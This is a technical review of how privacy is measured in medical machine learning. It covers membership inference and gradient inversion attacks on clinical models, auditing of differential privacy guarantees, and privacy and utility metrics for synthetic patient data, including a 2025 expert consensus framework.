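For a medical study, the most practical choice is to report the usual epsilon and delta for comparison with older work, the equivalent epsilon at false positive rates of 1% and 10%, and the training settings from which a reader can calculate the rest. This adds a few lines to a paper and requires no new training. It cannot make up for the wrong privacy unit, because numbers calculated per image would still give no useful guarantee to a patient with many X-rays.

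## Testing trained models with privacy attacks

An epsilon is an upper limit on privacy leakage that researchers calculate from the training settings. In an attack test, researchers attack a model themselves and count how often they succeed. If the model has an epsilon, the test can show how far known attacks fall short of that limit or expose a mistake in the calculation. If the model has no epsilon, the test may be the only numerical evidence of what it leaks.

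Most federated studies of cancer imaging are in the second position. Of the 68 that Shi and colleagues reviewed, 36 (52.9%) relied only on keeping the data at the hospitals, and seven (10.3%) used differential privacy. Another 16 shared only part of the model or some intermediate data, which gives an attacker less information but does not guarantee privacy. Mohammadi and colleagues note that stronger attackers have bypassed defences that clip, prune or mask the gradients.

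### How a membership test works

Membership inference, which tests whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training data, matters most when the training group was narrow. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so a successful attack reveals a diagnosis. Federated learning does not protect against this attack, because the attacker needs only the finished model.

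Membership inference attacks work because models are often slightly more confident about records they trained on. To test such an attack, researchers need *members*, records that were in the training data, and *non-members*, records that were not. They give each record a score, such as the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis, and classify every record that scores above a threshold as a member.

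One threshold for all records works badly. Suppose models give an easy scan 99% confidence whether or not they trained on it, and a hard scan about 40% if they did not and 90% if they did. A threshold of 95% would label the easy scan a member every time and the hard scan never. Carlini, Chien and colleagues proposed a solution, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021):

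1. Train many comparison models, often called *shadow models*, on similar data, some with the target record and some without it.
2. Note the confidence that each one gives the target record.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the rest.
4. Calculate how much better the attacked model's confidence fits the first curve than the second. This ratio is the score.

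For the hard scan, a confidence of 88% fits the first curve far better, so the attacker can be fairly sure that the scan was in the training data. For the easy scan, the two curves are about the same and the ratio is about 1. Attacks on image generators need a similar adjustment, and *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes one for medical images.

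### Accuracy, AUC and the true positive rate

Researchers measure an attack's success in three main ways. *Attack accuracy* is the share of correct guesses. *Attack AUC* is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. The *true positive rate at a low false positive rate* is the share of members the attack finds when its threshold is strict enough that it wrongly flags only, for example, 0.1% of non-members.

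Two hypothetical attacks are each tested on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Attack A recognises 100 members with certainty and can only guess about everyone else. Attack B gives members slightly higher scores on average than non-members, but no member stands out.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy | 50.5% | 53.5% |
| AUC | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| Members found at 10 false alarms (0.1%) | 110 | 18 |

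Attack A completely exposes 100 patients, while attack B leaves the attacker unsure about every patient. Yet by accuracy and AUC, A is close to random guessing and B is the bigger threat. Carlini and colleagues therefore argued for reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, and many later studies do.

This measure requires many non-members. With 1,000 of them, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means a single false alarm. The Iraqi lung CT dataset has 110 patients, so if a team kept half of them out of training, it could not measure a false alarm rate below about 2% on one model. To measure lower rates, it would have to train many models on different halves and combine the attack's guesses.

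### Planting records to find the worst case

The true positive rate is still an average over patients, so it can hide a serious leak about one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) demonstrates this with a deliberately absurd defence that publishes only whether one chosen person was in the training data. Across 10,000 training-set members, this adds 0.01 percentage points to the true positive rate, so the defence passes the usual test. Testing more people makes it look even better, though the chosen person still has no privacy.

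The same thing happens with ordinary models. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 4% of members overall. For the most exposed photograph, it succeeded 99.9% of the time, with the false positive rate calculated for that photograph alone. The most exposed images had wrong labels, or were ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. The equivalent in a hospital dataset would probably be a rare disease or a misread scan.

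Hardly anyone can train 20,000 models, so the team used *canaries*, planted records that imitate the most exposed ones. They planted 500 and trained 64 models, with each canary in half of them. They attacked each model using the other 63 for comparison. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false alarms. Photographs with random wrong labels came close to the worst case. The 500 most exposed real photographs fell short of it, with a true positive rate of only 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few.

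The team used canaries and better-adapted attacks to test five defences that have no formal guarantee. The true positive rates were between two and more than 50 times as high as in a standard test on random photographs. The ranking of the defences also changed. One defence, which trains its final model only on synthetic images, looked the most private in the standard test but was the second worst on mislabelled canaries, where the attack found 72.2% of members.

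Aerni and colleagues also trained a model by DP-SGD with so little noise that its epsilon was above 100 million, which guarantees practically no privacy. Even so, the attack's true positive rate was at least 5.5 times as high against every other defence of similar accuracy. The noise in Hoang's Alzheimer's models may have had a similar effect.

These results all come from one set of non-medical photographs, and canaries are artificial. A hospital dataset with carefully checked labels may contain no record as vulnerable to privacy attacks as a mislabelled canary.

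### Tests on medical data, patient by patient

Knolle and colleagues ran the test on seven clinical datasets of X-rays, mammograms, skin and eye images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. They then calculated an attack AUC for each record by comparing the models that had trained on it with those that had not:

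AUC = Φ( (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²) )

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence from models trained on the record, m₀ and s₀ are the same for the other models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula uses confidence on the *logit* scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where the values are closer to a bell curve. For the hard scan above, 90% and 40% become 2.20 and −0.41. If both standard deviations are 1, the AUC is Φ(1.84), or 0.97. Each patient gets the score of their most exposed record, since recognising one record is enough to show that the patient took part.

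Attacks did little better than guessing across all records combined, but every dataset had a few patients whom an attacker could identify almost perfectly. Larger models exposed more of these patients. On the skin images, no patient reached an attack AUC of 0.95 with the smallest network, but about one in ten did with a large pretrained network, which was also much better at diagnosis. The skin dataset has no patient identifiers, so the team had to treat each image as a separate person.

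Small groups were often overrepresented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency data, records of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared in this 1% more than twice as often as expected from their share of the data. Some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker had only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, or only one of the 12 leads of an electrocardiogram.

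The harm from a successful attack also depends on what the attacker already knows. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes that a model trained on health records should fail the test if the information needed for a successful attack would also single out the person, as a unique diagnosis might. An attacker may not need a record from the training set. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's old records shifts a model's predictions on that patient's later records, even after the patient's health has changed.

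Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, applied Knolle's method to a common way of building X-ray classifiers. They trained only a small classifier on the features produced by existing image models, which they left unchanged. The classifier was either *linear*, meaning a weighted sum of the features, or a small neural network. The table shows some of the results from two public X-ray collections. In the last column, a patient counts as highly exposed if their own attack AUC is at least 0.9.

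| X-rays, image model and classifier | Diagnostic AUC | Attack AUC | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Highly exposed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| CheXpert, BiomedCLIP, network | 0.731 | 0.698 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| CheXpert, RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| CheXpert, RAD-DINO, network | 0.766 | 0.907 | 12.4% | 59.6% |
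| NIH, RAD-DINO, linear | 0.799 | 0.692 | 4.8% | 1.5% |

The second and third rows have nearly the same attack AUC. The attack's true positive rate is higher for the third, but the share of highly exposed patients is larger for the second, so a paper that reports only one of these two measures can make either model look more private.

Training time mattered as much as the type of classifier. The network on RAD-DINO features had an attack AUC of 0.694 after five passes through the data and 0.907 after 30. Its diagnostic AUC was 0.770 both times. Knolle's team kept the version of each model that did best on new data, which limits this kind of overfitting and is likely one reason their overall attack results on CheXpert were so much lower.

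RAD-DINO's training data also included CheXpert images. Askari and Golnari varied only which patients the small classifier trained on, so their test can't detect anything the image model had memorised about those patients. They treat the CheXpert results for RAD-DINO as an upper bound on how an image model suited to the data would behave.

### How the test design can inflate the result

Scoring each patient by their most exposed image makes patients with more images look more exposed, even when there is no leakage. In that case, an attack AUC estimated from 200 models has a random error of about 0.04. A patient with one X-ray would score about 0.50 on average, while a patient with ten would score about 0.56, because the highest of ten random errors is usually positive. When Askari and Golnari assigned membership at random, so that no real leakage was possible, 1% of patients still scored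 above roughly 0.606.

This affects conclusions about who is at risk. When each patient was scored by their most exposed image, the number of images explained 19% to 33% of the variation between patients in the main CheXpert models. When the score was the average over images, or came from one random image, the number of images explained at most 4%, except in one model. Someone who holds several of a patient's images has more chances to succeed, so the maximum is a reasonable measure of risk, but papers should also report the average and the random-membership result.

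Researchers also usually draw the training sets for all their models from the same pool of patients. Two random halves of a pool share about half their patients, so the models are more alike than models trained on fresh patients would be. This makes the bell curves too narrow, so they overlap too little. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance is multiplied by about 1 − N/P, where N is the number of records in each training set and P is the number in the pool. When each training set is half the pool, the factor is 0.5, and a true attack AUC of 0.88 would appear as 0.95.

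Both X-ray studies used halves of their data, so their counts of highly exposed patients are probably too high. But the correction is an upper estimate, because some of the variation comes from random choices in training and does not shrink. On one of Jälkö's datasets, the simple correction was too large, and separating the two sources of variation worked better. The evidence that some patients are much more exposed than others holds either way, since the correction moves all the scores towards 0.5 without changing their order much.

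Pooling many people's scores causes a different error. A single threshold with a false positive rate of 0.1% overall may have 1% for some people and almost zero for others. In Jälkö's experiments, this made the average risk look higher than it was. Rescaling each person's scores, using the mean and spread from models that had not trained on that person, brought the estimate close to the true average with only 64 models and no extra training.

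Members and non-members can also differ in ways unrelated to training. Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available X-ray models, one trained on CheXpert from Stanford and the other on MIMIC-CXR from Boston. They used each model's own dataset as members and the other's as non-members. The attacks reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65 with a single comparison model and no special hardware. Real attackers would face such differences too, but the attacks may have succeeded partly because each model was more confident about its own hospital's images, including those of patients it never saw.

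The problem is common when researchers test a model they did not train. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) found limited but measurable leakage from a language model tuned on intensive-care and other hospital records, and acknowledged the weakness of choosing members and non-members after tuning.

### Rebuilding images from federated updates

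Membership tests target the finished model, while gradient inversion targets the updates that hospitals send during federated training. Das, Amini and Wu (2024), in *In-depth Analysis of Privacy Threats in Federated Learning for Medical Data*, tested such attacks on skin cancer photographs, COVID-19 chest X-rays and brain tumour MRI scans. They rebuilt medical images accurately and found that adding random noise to the gradients, the most common defence, may not always prevent this reconstruction.

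The set-up used by Das's team probably explains part of the difference from the more sceptical findings of Valadi and colleagues on modern networks. In the algorithm Das's team describes, each client sends the gradient itself instead of a model it has trained for a while, and their networks include LeNet, a small design from the 1990s.

Das and colleagues use three measures of an attack's success. *Mean squared error* is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images, and is 0 for a perfect copy. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small areas, and is 1 for a perfect copy. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked images that are rebuilt successfully, which depends on how success is defined.

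None of these measures tests whether anyone could recognise the patient. For example, an X-ray might have pixel values from 0 to 1. If the rebuilt image is perfect except that every pixel is 0.1 too bright, the mean squared error is 0.01, and a radiologist would see that it is the same X-ray. If the rebuilt image is exact except for a missing pacemaker, which covers 1% of the image and changes those pixels by 0.5, the error is 0.0025, four times lower, although the image lacks its most recognisable feature. SSIM mostly ignores the change in brightness, but it also averages over the image and so gives the pacemaker little weight.

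Medical images also resemble one another. If chest X-rays from two different patients typically have an SSIM of 0.65, a reconstructed image with an SSIM of 0.68 to the original may be little more than an average chest X-ray. The score is meaningful only when compared with the similarity between different patients' images.

A more direct test would mix another X-ray of the same patient with X-rays of 99 strangers and have a matching program or a radiologist pick the person in the rebuilt image. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time. This test would also better show how well added noise protects patients, because noise can worsen a similarity score while leaving the ribs, implants and heart outline recognisable.

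The effect of added noise also depends on the size of the gradients. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hides gradient values of around 0.001 but barely changes values of around 1. If a study adds noise without clipping the gradients, readers can compare its noise level with another study's only if the study also reports how large the gradients were.

### Weak attacks and audits

An attack can fail because it was poorly designed, as with YOLOv8-nano in the tests by Valadi and colleagues. One defence that Aerni and colleagues tested scrambles the confidence values a model reports and keeps only the order of the diagnoses. LiRA, which relies on confidence values, found 2.1% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. The team then tried a simple attack that used only the predicted label, checking whether the model still classified 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image correctly. It found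 nearly three times as many members. The defence had hidden the confidence values that LiRA uses, but the model still contained information about membership.

Anyone who proposes a defence has a reason to stop testing at the first attack that fails, and stopping there makes weak defences look strong. A fair test uses an attack designed with full knowledge of the defence. Two defences can't be ranked if they were tested with attacks of different strength.

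Researchers can also use an attack to check, or *audit*, a claimed epsilon. Epsilon limits the ratio of an attack's true positive rate to its false positive rate, so a measured ratio sets a minimum for epsilon. In the fourth row of the X-ray table, the ratio is 12.4% to 0.1%, or 124. If delta is negligible, the training procedure's patient-level epsilon must be at least ln(124), about 4.8.

A privacy attack would be useful in a case like the training run by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues in which the accounting software reported an epsilon of 1.99 even though the training had no privacy guarantee. An attack that identified 20% of training-set members at a 1% false positive rate would have proved the figure wrong. If the attack had identified only 3%, the figure could still have been wrong, because an audit can disprove an epsilon but cannot confirm one.

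Knolle's team found that some patients had an attack AUC above the limit implied by a valid epsilon of 1 per record. The guarantee still held because it covered single records, and these patients had several.

Computing time limits auditing more than anything else. Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiments would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor, even though they shrank most images to 64 by 64 pixels. A group of hospitals could hardly repeat a real federated training run 200 times, so it would have to audit a simulation that divides the data among sites in the same way. Some methods avoid repeated training by planting many canaries in a single run, but Jälkö and colleagues cite work showing that the reliability of such audits is fundamentally limited.

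### What an attack report needs to state

Two attack results are comparable only if the following match, or if the reader can see how they differ:

- **The attacker's access.** The attacker may see only predicted labels, confidence values, the model's parameters or each hospital's updates, and may hold the full patient record or a few facts from it.
- **The attack and how the team adapted it.** This includes the name of the attack, any changes made for the defence, and whether the targets were ordinary patients or canaries.
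- **The number of comparison models.** The paper should also give the share of the patient pool used to train each one, and any correction for drawing them all from one pool.
- **The ratio of members to non-members.** Attack accuracy depends on this ratio, just as diagnostic accuracy depends on how common a disease is. The true and false positive rates don't, but the meaning of an alarm does. Attack A above finds 110 members with 10 false alarms when the groups are equal. With 100 non-members for every member, it raises 1,000 false alarms for the same 110 members, so about nine in ten alarms are wrong.
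- **Patients or images.** The team should assign whole patients to training or testing. Knolle's team first assigned single records and underestimated the risk for patients with several similar ones, probably because models that had not seen one image had often seen another from the same person. The paper also has to say how it combined a patient's images into one score.
- **The model's size, training length and diagnostic accuracy.** Without these, a reader may credit a privacy method with a difference that came from stopping the training earlier.

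## Measuring the privacy and usefulness of synthetic patient data

A hospital that releases artificial records instead of a model has to evaluate a whole dataset, which others may use in ways the hospital can't foresee. Researchers usually measure three things: *fidelity* (how closely the artificial records resemble real ones), *utility* (how well they serve a particular task), and *disclosure risk* (how much they reveal about the patients whose data was used to create them).

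Papers use the terms "fidelity" and "utility" differently. *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* (Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two apart. *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data* (Miletic and Sariyar, 2025) treats fidelity as a kind of utility, in line with a 2025 scoping review of metrics for medical synthetic data by Kaabachi and colleagues. A "utility score" in one paper may therefore be called a resemblance score in another.

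### Resemblance to real records

The simplest check compares real and synthetic data one column at a time. Suppose a hospital has records of 500 men and 500 women, and 100 of the women are pregnant. A generator that draws each column separately gets the proportions of women and pregnant patients right, but about half of its pregnant patients are men. Comparing pairs of columns reveals this error. It would still not show that the synthetic data had lost a bleeding risk that arises only when a patient takes two particular drugs together.

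To compare whole records, researchers train a classifier to tell real patients from synthetic ones. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish them. This check can miss problems in small groups. If one real patient in 1,000 has a rare disease and the generator leaves that disease out, a classifier that spots every such patient but can't distinguish the others still has an AUC of only 0.5005. *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* also measures the share of generated records that violate clinical knowledge derived from the real data.

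An exact copy of the real records would do extremely well on nearly all of these measures. Nanevski's team therefore calculated every score with the original training data in place of synthetic data, as the worst case of memorisation, and reported each generator's scores relative to these results.

### Usefulness for a task

The usual test of utility is *train on synthetic, test on real*. Researchers train one model on synthetic records and another on real records, then test both on the same real patients. If their AUCs for predicting falls are 0.76 and 0.80 respectively, using synthetic data lowered the AUC by 0.04. The generator's training data must exclude the test patients, or the synthetic records may carry information about them.

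This test covers only the outcome that the team chose. If that outcome can be predicted mostly from age and earlier falls, synthetic data can pass even when every other column is badly wrong. The test also measures prediction, while many medical researchers want to estimate an effect, such as how much a patient's sex changes the odds of complications after surgery.

El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*, tested whether an analysis of synthetic data estimates an effect correctly. They treated three real datasets (a colon cancer trial, a Canadian health survey and a Danish cancer registry) as whole populations and drew 1,000 samples from each. They trained two generators on each sample. *Sequential synthesis* uses decision trees to generate one column at a time, and CTGAN is a generative adversarial network for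 tables. They then drew 20 synthetic datasets from each generator and estimated one effect by logistic regression.

An ordinary analysis of a single synthetic dataset gave misleading confidence intervals because it ignored the randomness that the generator adds. To correct for this, the analyst multiplies the usual variance by k/n + 1/m, where k is the number of synthetic records in each dataset, n is the number of real records and m is the number of synthetic datasets whose results are averaged. With one dataset of the original size, the factor is 2 and the interval becomes 1.41 times as wide. With ten datasets of that size, the factor is 1.1 and the interval becomes 5% wider. Ten datasets were enough for good results with sequential synthesis.

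Generating more records per dataset hardly improves precision. Ten times as many would shrink an uncorrected interval to about a third of its width, even though the study has no new patients. The corrected interval would be only about 4% narrower than with ten datasets of the original size.

On the colon cancer data, CTGAN's results agreed acceptably with the analysis of the real sample, but its estimates were badly biased relative to the true population value and it often failed to detect the effect. It did well in both comparisons on the Danish data and badly in both on the Canadian survey. Sequential synthesis did well throughout. That ranking deserves some caution because El Emam's team had more experience with sequential synthesis and used a version of CTGAN with limited tuning.

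### Distance to the closest record

The most common privacy check for synthetic data finds the real training record most similar to each synthetic record and measures the distance between the two. Differences in numerical columns add to the distance in proportion to their size, and each mismatch in a categorical column adds a fixed amount.

Suppose the distance between two patients is their age gap divided by 100, plus 1 if their sex differs and 1 if their diagnosis differs. The table compares two synthetic patients with three real ones. Fabry disease is a rare inherited disorder.

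| Real patient | Distance from synthetic woman, 50, asthma | Distance from synthetic woman, 53, Fabry disease |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 34, asthma | 0.16 | 1.19 |
| Man, 71, heart failure | 2.21 | 2.18 |
| Woman, 52, Fabry disease | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| **Closest record** | **0.16** | **0.01** |

The second synthetic patient is nearly a copy of the real woman with Fabry disease. Anyone who knows her could recognise her and read the rest of the row.

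Some researchers report the mean distance between synthetic records and the training data as a privacy score. Others run a pass-or-fail test, which compares the 5th percentile of the distances with the 5th percentile for real patients left out of the generator's training data. The synthetic dataset passes if, by this measure, its records are no closer to the training data than those patients' records are.

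Neither the mean distance nor the 5th percentile would reveal the near-copy of the woman with Fabry disease. If the other 999 synthetic records have an average distance of 0.16, her near-copy lowers the mean only to 0.15985. It moves the 5th percentile by one place in a sorted list of 1,000.

Two related measures also fail to catch the near-copy. The *identical match share* counts only exact copies, so it misses a record whose age differs by one year. The *nearest neighbour distance ratio* divides the distance to the closest real record by the distance to the second closest. The near-copy's ratio of 0.01/1.19, or 0.008, is a clear warning, but the standard test again uses only the 5th percentile.

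A short distance between synthetic and real records can also wrongly suggest a privacy leak. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that when real records cluster, synthetic ones will lie close to them even if no single patient influenced the generator. For example, healthy 30-year-olds with normal blood tests have similar records, so a generator can produce another such record without having learned anything private.

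### Attacks on datasets that pass

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) checked the distance test against membership inference attacks in *The DCR Delusion*. They used three older generators, including CTGAN, on three public tables, two of census records and one of bank customers. For each of the nine combinations of generator and table, they targeted 100 unusual records. The attack on each target used 1,000 comparison models, half of them trained with the target, to learn how including it in training changes the synthetic data.

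In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed the distance, distance ratio and identical match checks. The highest failure rate was 12%, for the BayNet generator on British census data. Yet in most combinations the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a substantial share of the targets, and for some it exceeded 0.8. On the British data, the attack worked equally well when the datasets that had failed were left out.

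Since these targets were outliers, the team repeated the attack on all 1,000 training records of one US census sample, again with BayNet. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54. With about 1,000 test models for each record, random error in the AUC is around 0.02, so chance can't explain why 200 records reached 0.6. Every dataset had passed, and changing the percentile in the distance test to any value from 0 to 10 made no difference.

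The study also tested two *diffusion models*, newer generators that turn random noise into records step by step. All 20 synthetic datasets passed the distance test, but an attacker with access to the model itself identified more than 20% of members with no false alarms on all ten datasets from one generator and on more than half from the other. With only 200 non-members per dataset, the true false-alarm rate could be about 1%, but finding 20% of members would still be far better than guessing.

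The mean distance was no better as a privacy score. Greater distance should mean less leakage, so a useful score would have a strongly negative correlation with the attack's success. On the diffusion models, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to 0.47, and with ten datasets in each comparison, even 0.47 could be chance.

One record in the American census sample illustrates the failure. It belongs to the only person whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". CTGAN produced that value in 92% of the synthetic datasets when this person was in the training data and never otherwise, so anyone who sees it knows that the person was included. The attack's AUC for this record was 0.94. But the synthetic records containing the value were not the closest ones to the real person, because their other columns differed.

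The results show that passing a distance test is poor evidence of privacy. They don't measure how many patients a real attacker would find in a hospital's synthetic data, because none of these tables contains medical data, and the attacker in the main experiments knows the target's full record and has similar data to train on.

### What published studies measure

Miletic and Sariyar reviewed 115 studies that generated health data recorded over time, such as heart signals and sequences of hospital visits. Every study measured utility in some way, but most did not test privacy.

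| Evaluation | Share of the 115 studies |
|---|---|
| Descriptive statistics, such as averages and distributions | 96% |
| Predictive performance | 86% |
| Visual or expert inspection | 63% |
| Clinical realism | 56% |
| Statistical inference, such as effect sizes | 30% |
| Empirical privacy tests (attacks or distances) | 22% |
| Differential privacy | about 6% |
| Safeguards built into the design | 2% |
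| No privacy evaluation | 70% |

The share for statistical inference may be too high, since the review also reports 29 such studies, which is 25%. Some teams that used differential privacy did not report epsilon or delta.

According to *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, Kaabachi's scoping review of medical synthetic data also concluded that most published studies do not evaluate privacy risk.

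A stated privacy target may be meaningless. *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* lists a minimum distance to the closest record of "≥0" among its targets. Every dataset meets this target because a distance is never negative. The study's real evidence on privacy is the AUC of about 0.50 from its membership inference attack.

### The 2025 consensus framework

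In *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) tried to settle which privacy measures researchers should use. They ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts rate statements anonymously, see the group's ratings and then rate the statements again.

The organisers picked candidates mainly from the editorial board of a data privacy journal and the committee of a conference on privacy in statistical databases, then added nominated experts. They invited 20 people and 13 accepted. All were technical specialists, and the organisers deliberately left out lay people and members of ethics committees. Before voting, the panel reviewed a long report on existing metrics, which experts from six privacy and health regulators also commented on.

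All 13 participants voted in each of three rounds in 2024, rating every statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Voting stopped when the ratings no longer changed significantly between rounds. A statement reached consensus if the middle half of its ratings spanned no more than one point, and agreement if the median was also above 3. Ten of the final 11 statements met both conditions.

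| Topic | Statement, in brief | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Base measures on the facts an attacker is likely to know | 4 |
| Targets | Test all records, not a preselected "vulnerable" group | 5 |
| Record similarity | Do not report it as a privacy measure by itself | 4 |
| Membership | Use current measures only where their assumptions hold | 4 |
| Membership | Report F1 relative to a naive guess | 5 |
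| Attributes | Count only what attackers learn about people in the data | 5 |
| Attributes | Compare with people outside the data | 5 |
| Attributes | Object only if the absolute risk is high as well | 4 |
| Differential privacy | Test for disclosure anyway, unless epsilon is close to 0 | 5 |
| Random variation | Report results for single and multiple synthetic datasets | 5 |
| Membership threshold | Use a relative F1 of 0.2 as the reference value | 3 (uncertain) |

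The panel had three objections to using record similarity to measure privacy. A synthetic record's closeness to a real one matters little if nobody could identify the real patient. One synthetic record can be the closest match for several patients. A synthetic record can also match a patient's age and postcode but give the wrong diagnosis, and so reveal nothing true. Similarity can still be used as one step in an attack.

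In the organisers' simulations, the estimated membership risk fell on average as they included more columns, although many measures assume that the attacker knows every column, supposedly the worst case. A likely reason is that matches on five columns are common enough to exploit and become rare by 50.

Yao's experiment supports the advice to test all records, because the method for picking vulnerable targets missed many of the records that the attack could expose. Testing them all takes a lot of computation, though, because the attack needs a new set of models for each record.

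The panel's example for membership is a synthetic dataset about people with HIV. Researchers describe the danger that a neighbour learns that someone is in the data and therefore has HIV. But the usual test draws all its targets from people with HIV, so learning that a target is in the data reveals nothing new about their diagnosis. The proportion of members also differs between the test and the neighbour's situation, and success in one doesn't imply success in the other.

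As in diagnosis, F1 depends on the proportion of positives, which here are the targets who are members. If half the targets are members, calling everyone a member gives an F1 of 0.67 without any use of the synthetic data. In El Emam's colon cancer example, the sample was 1,420 people out of about 1.4 million patients, and the same guess gives an F1 of 0.002. The *relative F1* removes this effect by measuring how far an attack improves on the naive guess. El Emam's three datasets had relative F1 scores between 0.004 and 0.08, and the team called the risk low because earlier work had used 0.2 as the limit.

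The panel did not endorse that limit, even though El Emam, who had helped develop the relative F1, also helped design the Delphi study and sat on the panel. The organisers had also proposed thresholds for attribute disclosure, but dropped them because the evidence for them came from ordinary prediction, not privacy.

*Attribute disclosure* means that an attacker uses the synthetic data and facts they already know about a person to infer something sensitive, such as a diagnosis. Accurate inference is not always a leak. If synthetic data shows that smoking causes lung disease, an attacker can make a better guess about any smoker, even one who was never in the dataset. The panel therefore compares the attack's AUC for members with its AUC for non-members. If both are 0.9, the attacker has learned general medical patterns. If they are 0.9 and 0.6, the attacker can infer more about members because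 their records were in the dataset. A gap matters less if the attacker does no better than chance even for members.

The recommendation on differential privacy is easy to defend for an epsilon of 8, which guarantees very little protection. It is less convincing for a patient-level epsilon of 1, which strictly limits any attack, although a test could still expose a programming error.

With only 13 voters, a test for significant change between rounds can easily miss a real shift of opinion. Pilgram's team also acknowledges that some panellists misunderstood the stopping rule, which may have pushed them towards consensus. The framework covers only tables with one row per person, so it does not explain how to test synthetic scans or clinical notes.

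### Whether generators change rank

Nanevski and colleagues compared 11 generators on nine datasets, using 13 fidelity measures, 19 privacy measures and one utility measure. No generator was best in all three categories. Three generators with differential privacy (PATE-GAN, DP-WGAN and PrivBayes) mostly ranked as the most private but did worse than the others on fidelity and utility. The forest-based generator ARF and the diffusion model TabDiff were usually among the best on fidelity and utility.

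To see how far the rankings conflict, the team combined all 33 scores into a single scale that captures as much of the variation as possible. Fidelity and utility scores move a generator towards one end of the scale, and most privacy scores move it towards the other. The team then compared the order of generators on this scale with their order by median fidelity and utility, and with their order by median privacy, using a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match.

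| Dataset | Match with fidelity and utility order | Match with privacy order |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (American census) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| AIDS | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Hospital discharge | 1.00 | −0.50 |

The census results imply that the generators' privacy ranking is close to the reverse of their fidelity and utility ranking, with a correlation of about −0.7 or lower. This conflict is weaker on the diabetes data. On the hospital discharge data, generators whose output was closer to the real records also tended to have better privacy scores, but this result is based on fewer generators because some could not run on the dataset. A study that tests generators on one dataset therefore can't assume that the same trade-off holds on others.

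The privacy measures also disagreed with each other. Two software tools tested whether an attacker could infer sensitive attributes, but their scores had opposite effects on the team's second scale. The 19 measures include distances of a kind the consensus panel rejected, and the membership attack targeted a classifier trained on real data rather than the generator. The median of all 19 is hard to interpret as a risk to patients.

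Most of the generators used default settings, and the team ran each combination once, except on two datasets, where it repeated the runs with different random starts. The exact ranks are therefore less reliable than the broad pattern.

### A fixed set of measures or a choice by use

A fixed set of measures would make studies comparable and stop researchers from picking the measure that makes their method look best. This is a risk because many teams introduce a privacy measure along with a generator. *A Review of Privacy Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) sets out 17 privacy measures and notes that each one shares the assumptions of the method it was built to assess. *Synthetic Tabular Data Evaluation in the Health Domain* (Hernadez, Epelde and colleagues, 2023) evaluates resemblance, utility and privacy together, which at least prevents a team from reporting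 only the one on which it does best.

The case for choosing by use is that a single ranking would mislead some users. A software tester needs plausible records in the right format, while an epidemiologist can't use a generator that gets effect sizes wrong, however well it predicts falls. Disclosure risk also depends on use, since more attackers can reach a downloadable dataset than one that named researchers open on a hospital's computer. Nanevski's team had hoped for fixed pass marks, but discussions with lawyers and data protection officers convinced them that these weren't possible.

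The two positions are compatible if every study reports a small common core and adds measures for its intended use. Miletic and Sariyar propose a checklist for the privacy part, which includes the assumed attacker, the details of each attack, confidence intervals and a baseline. Combined with the findings above, a workable core for patient tables would be:

- The performance of models trained on real and on synthetic records, for a named task and the same held-out patients.
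- At least one effect estimate from the real data and from ten combined synthetic datasets, with corrected confidence intervals.
- A membership attack on the generator itself, with the true positive rate at a low false positive rate and the number of highly exposed patients.
- An attribute inference attack on members and non-members, with a list of the facts that the attacker starts with.

Distance to the closest record can remain a quick first check, because a generator that mostly copies its training data will fail it. A dataset that passes still needs to be tested with the two attacks.

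## Setting baselines and reporting cost and uncertainty

Researchers measure the usefulness of synthetic data by comparing a model trained on it with one trained on real records. Most claims about federated and differentially private models also rest on a comparison with another model, so a weak baseline makes almost any method look good.

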